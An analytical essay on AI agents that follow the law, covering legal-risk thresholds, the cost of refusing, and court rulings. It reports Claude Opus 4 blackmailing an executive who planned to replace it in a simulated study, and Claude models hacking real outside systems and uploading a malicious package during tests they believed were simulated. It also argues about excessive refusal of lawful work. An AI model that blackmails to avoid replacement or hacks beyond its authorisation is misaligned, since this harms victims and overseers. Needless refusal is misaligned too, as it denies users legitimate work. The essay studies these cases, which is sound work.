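OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released tests that measure how well the models follow it (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Such tests are most informative when the right answer is known. When the law is unclear, it would be more useful to check whether a model refuses more often as the legal risk rises, and whether it gives the same answer when a question is reworded.

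Knowing the law does not ensure that a model will obey it, even when the law is as clear as it is on blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced the rate to 37 per cent. These models are several generations old, and the scenario left them few other options, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

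A more recent case concerns mistaken facts. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

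There was little doubt about the law here. Breaking into a computer is generally legal if its owner has agreed to the test and illegal if not, so the legality depended on whose computers these were. An agent's estimate of p therefore has to include the chance that it has the facts wrong. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure that its target is simulated, completing the exercise is worth $1,000 and a real break-in would do $999,000 of harm. The limit on p is then 0.1 per cent, but the chance of illegality is 5 per cent, 50 times the limit. Messaging the testers to check would have taken almost no effort.

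The incidents also show a danger in asking only whether an act is legal. The US anti-hacking statute punishes intentional access without authorization, and a person who honestly believed he had permission might lack the necessary intent. If the same reasoning applied to an AI system, its mistake could make the act lawful without reducing the harm to the victim. O'Keefe and colleagues list the mental states of AI agents as another open question. Until someone answers it, an agent should probably judge an act by what would be true if its assumptions were wrong.

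OpenAI tells its models to act as if their side effects were real, even in what looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. That exception would have covered these four cases, because the testers had said they were simulations. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, which is closer to what was needed. But the models that broke into outside systems were Claude models, so the written policy was not enough.

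### The cost of refusing

Refusing a doubtful job avoids the risk of breaking the law, but it also gives up the job's benefit if the job is lawful. Suppose agents face 1,000 separate jobs like the firm's, each with a 5 per cent chance of being illegal. If they do them all, 950 lawful jobs produce $950,000 of benefit and 50 illegal ones do $450,000 of harm. If they refuse them all, society loses the net benefit of $500,000 and gives up 19 lawful jobs for each violation prevented.

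Refusing can also be illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report describes a hypothetical agent that learns in training that men commit more violent crime than women, and so refuses some requests from men that it would accept from women. That could be unlawful discrimination, even though nobody designed the agent to do it. The law sometimes requires action, too. An agent that handles a developer's safety reports in California may be unsure whether an event counts as a critical incident. If it does, failing to report it by the deadline is a violation. OpenAI's instruction to do nothing when root rules conflict would not help much in that case.

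A further objection is that people do not want perfect obedience to every law. Legislators write many rules on the assumption that officials will enforce them selectively, and drivers who support speed limits still resent cameras that catch every small breach. The workshop report gives the example of European data protection law. If regulators moved from selective enforcement to automatic monitoring of the whole internet, rules they rarely enforce would start to matter, perhaps more than legislators intended. AI agents that refused to break any law would have the same effect without any regulator deciding on it.

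Copyright owners tolerate much copying that they could sue over, such as fan art. Website operators may be similarly tolerant, since many prohibit automated collection but rarely enforce the ban. If every AI agent obeyed these bans, they would be far more effective than courts have made them.

Law develops partly because people sometimes act on doubtful positions. Google started scanning library books years before a court approved it. An AI agent strictly barred from legally doubtful acts would have refused to do the scanning. It is reasonable for humans to decide when to test the law, since they can answer for it in court. An agent could then act on a doubtful position if a responsible person had seen the legal risk and accepted it in writing, as long as money could repair any harm.

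The objection is weaker against the actual proposal than against perfect obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues care much more about core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law than about minor rules such as those against jaywalking. A refusal is also milder than a fine, because the user can still do the job without the agent. But that will get harder as agents do more of the work. If an agent refuses to collect the data for a small firm with no programmers, the firm may have no practical way to get it.

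Competition pushes developers towards less caution. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for AI henchmen by default, and a developer whose agents refuse at a 5 per cent risk of breaking the law could lose customers to one whose agents refuse at 30 per cent. If developers raised their thresholds in response, much of the harm from excessive caution would disappear, but so would much of the protection. This is a good argument for setting legal limits for the most serious violations and letting developers choose how their agents handle minor ones.

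### One ruling and every copy

If AI agents follow the courts, one ruling can change the behaviour of all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge whose interpretation of a law binds every law-following AI. Even an honest judge has personal views about the law, and a mistake that would normally affect two parties would then affect millions of people. Litigants would also have a strong reason to look for the judge most likely to agree with them.

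In the Amazon case, the trial judge's order against Perplexity's shopping agent applied to no other company. If every shopping agent had treated the judge's reading of "access" as settled law, they would all have stayed off Amazon for five months because of a ruling that did not last.

An agent that forecasts rulings would be less vulnerable to a single decision than one that adopts the latest ruling. A good forecaster would treat one trial judge's decision as evidence and adjust its estimate. But if the estimate was already close to the agent's limit, even a small adjustment could make every copy of the agent switch from acting to refusing.

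O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes over the law that governs these agents. Congress already requires three-judge panels for some election cases. If one judge in ten holds an eccentric view of some law, the chance that a single judge gets it wrong is 10 per cent, and the chance that at least two of three do is 2.8 per cent. A panel would not make the outcome more predictable on a question that divides judges evenly. An agent with a 10 per cent limit would have to refuse a job that depended on such a question, or ask for permission, until a higher court settled the law.
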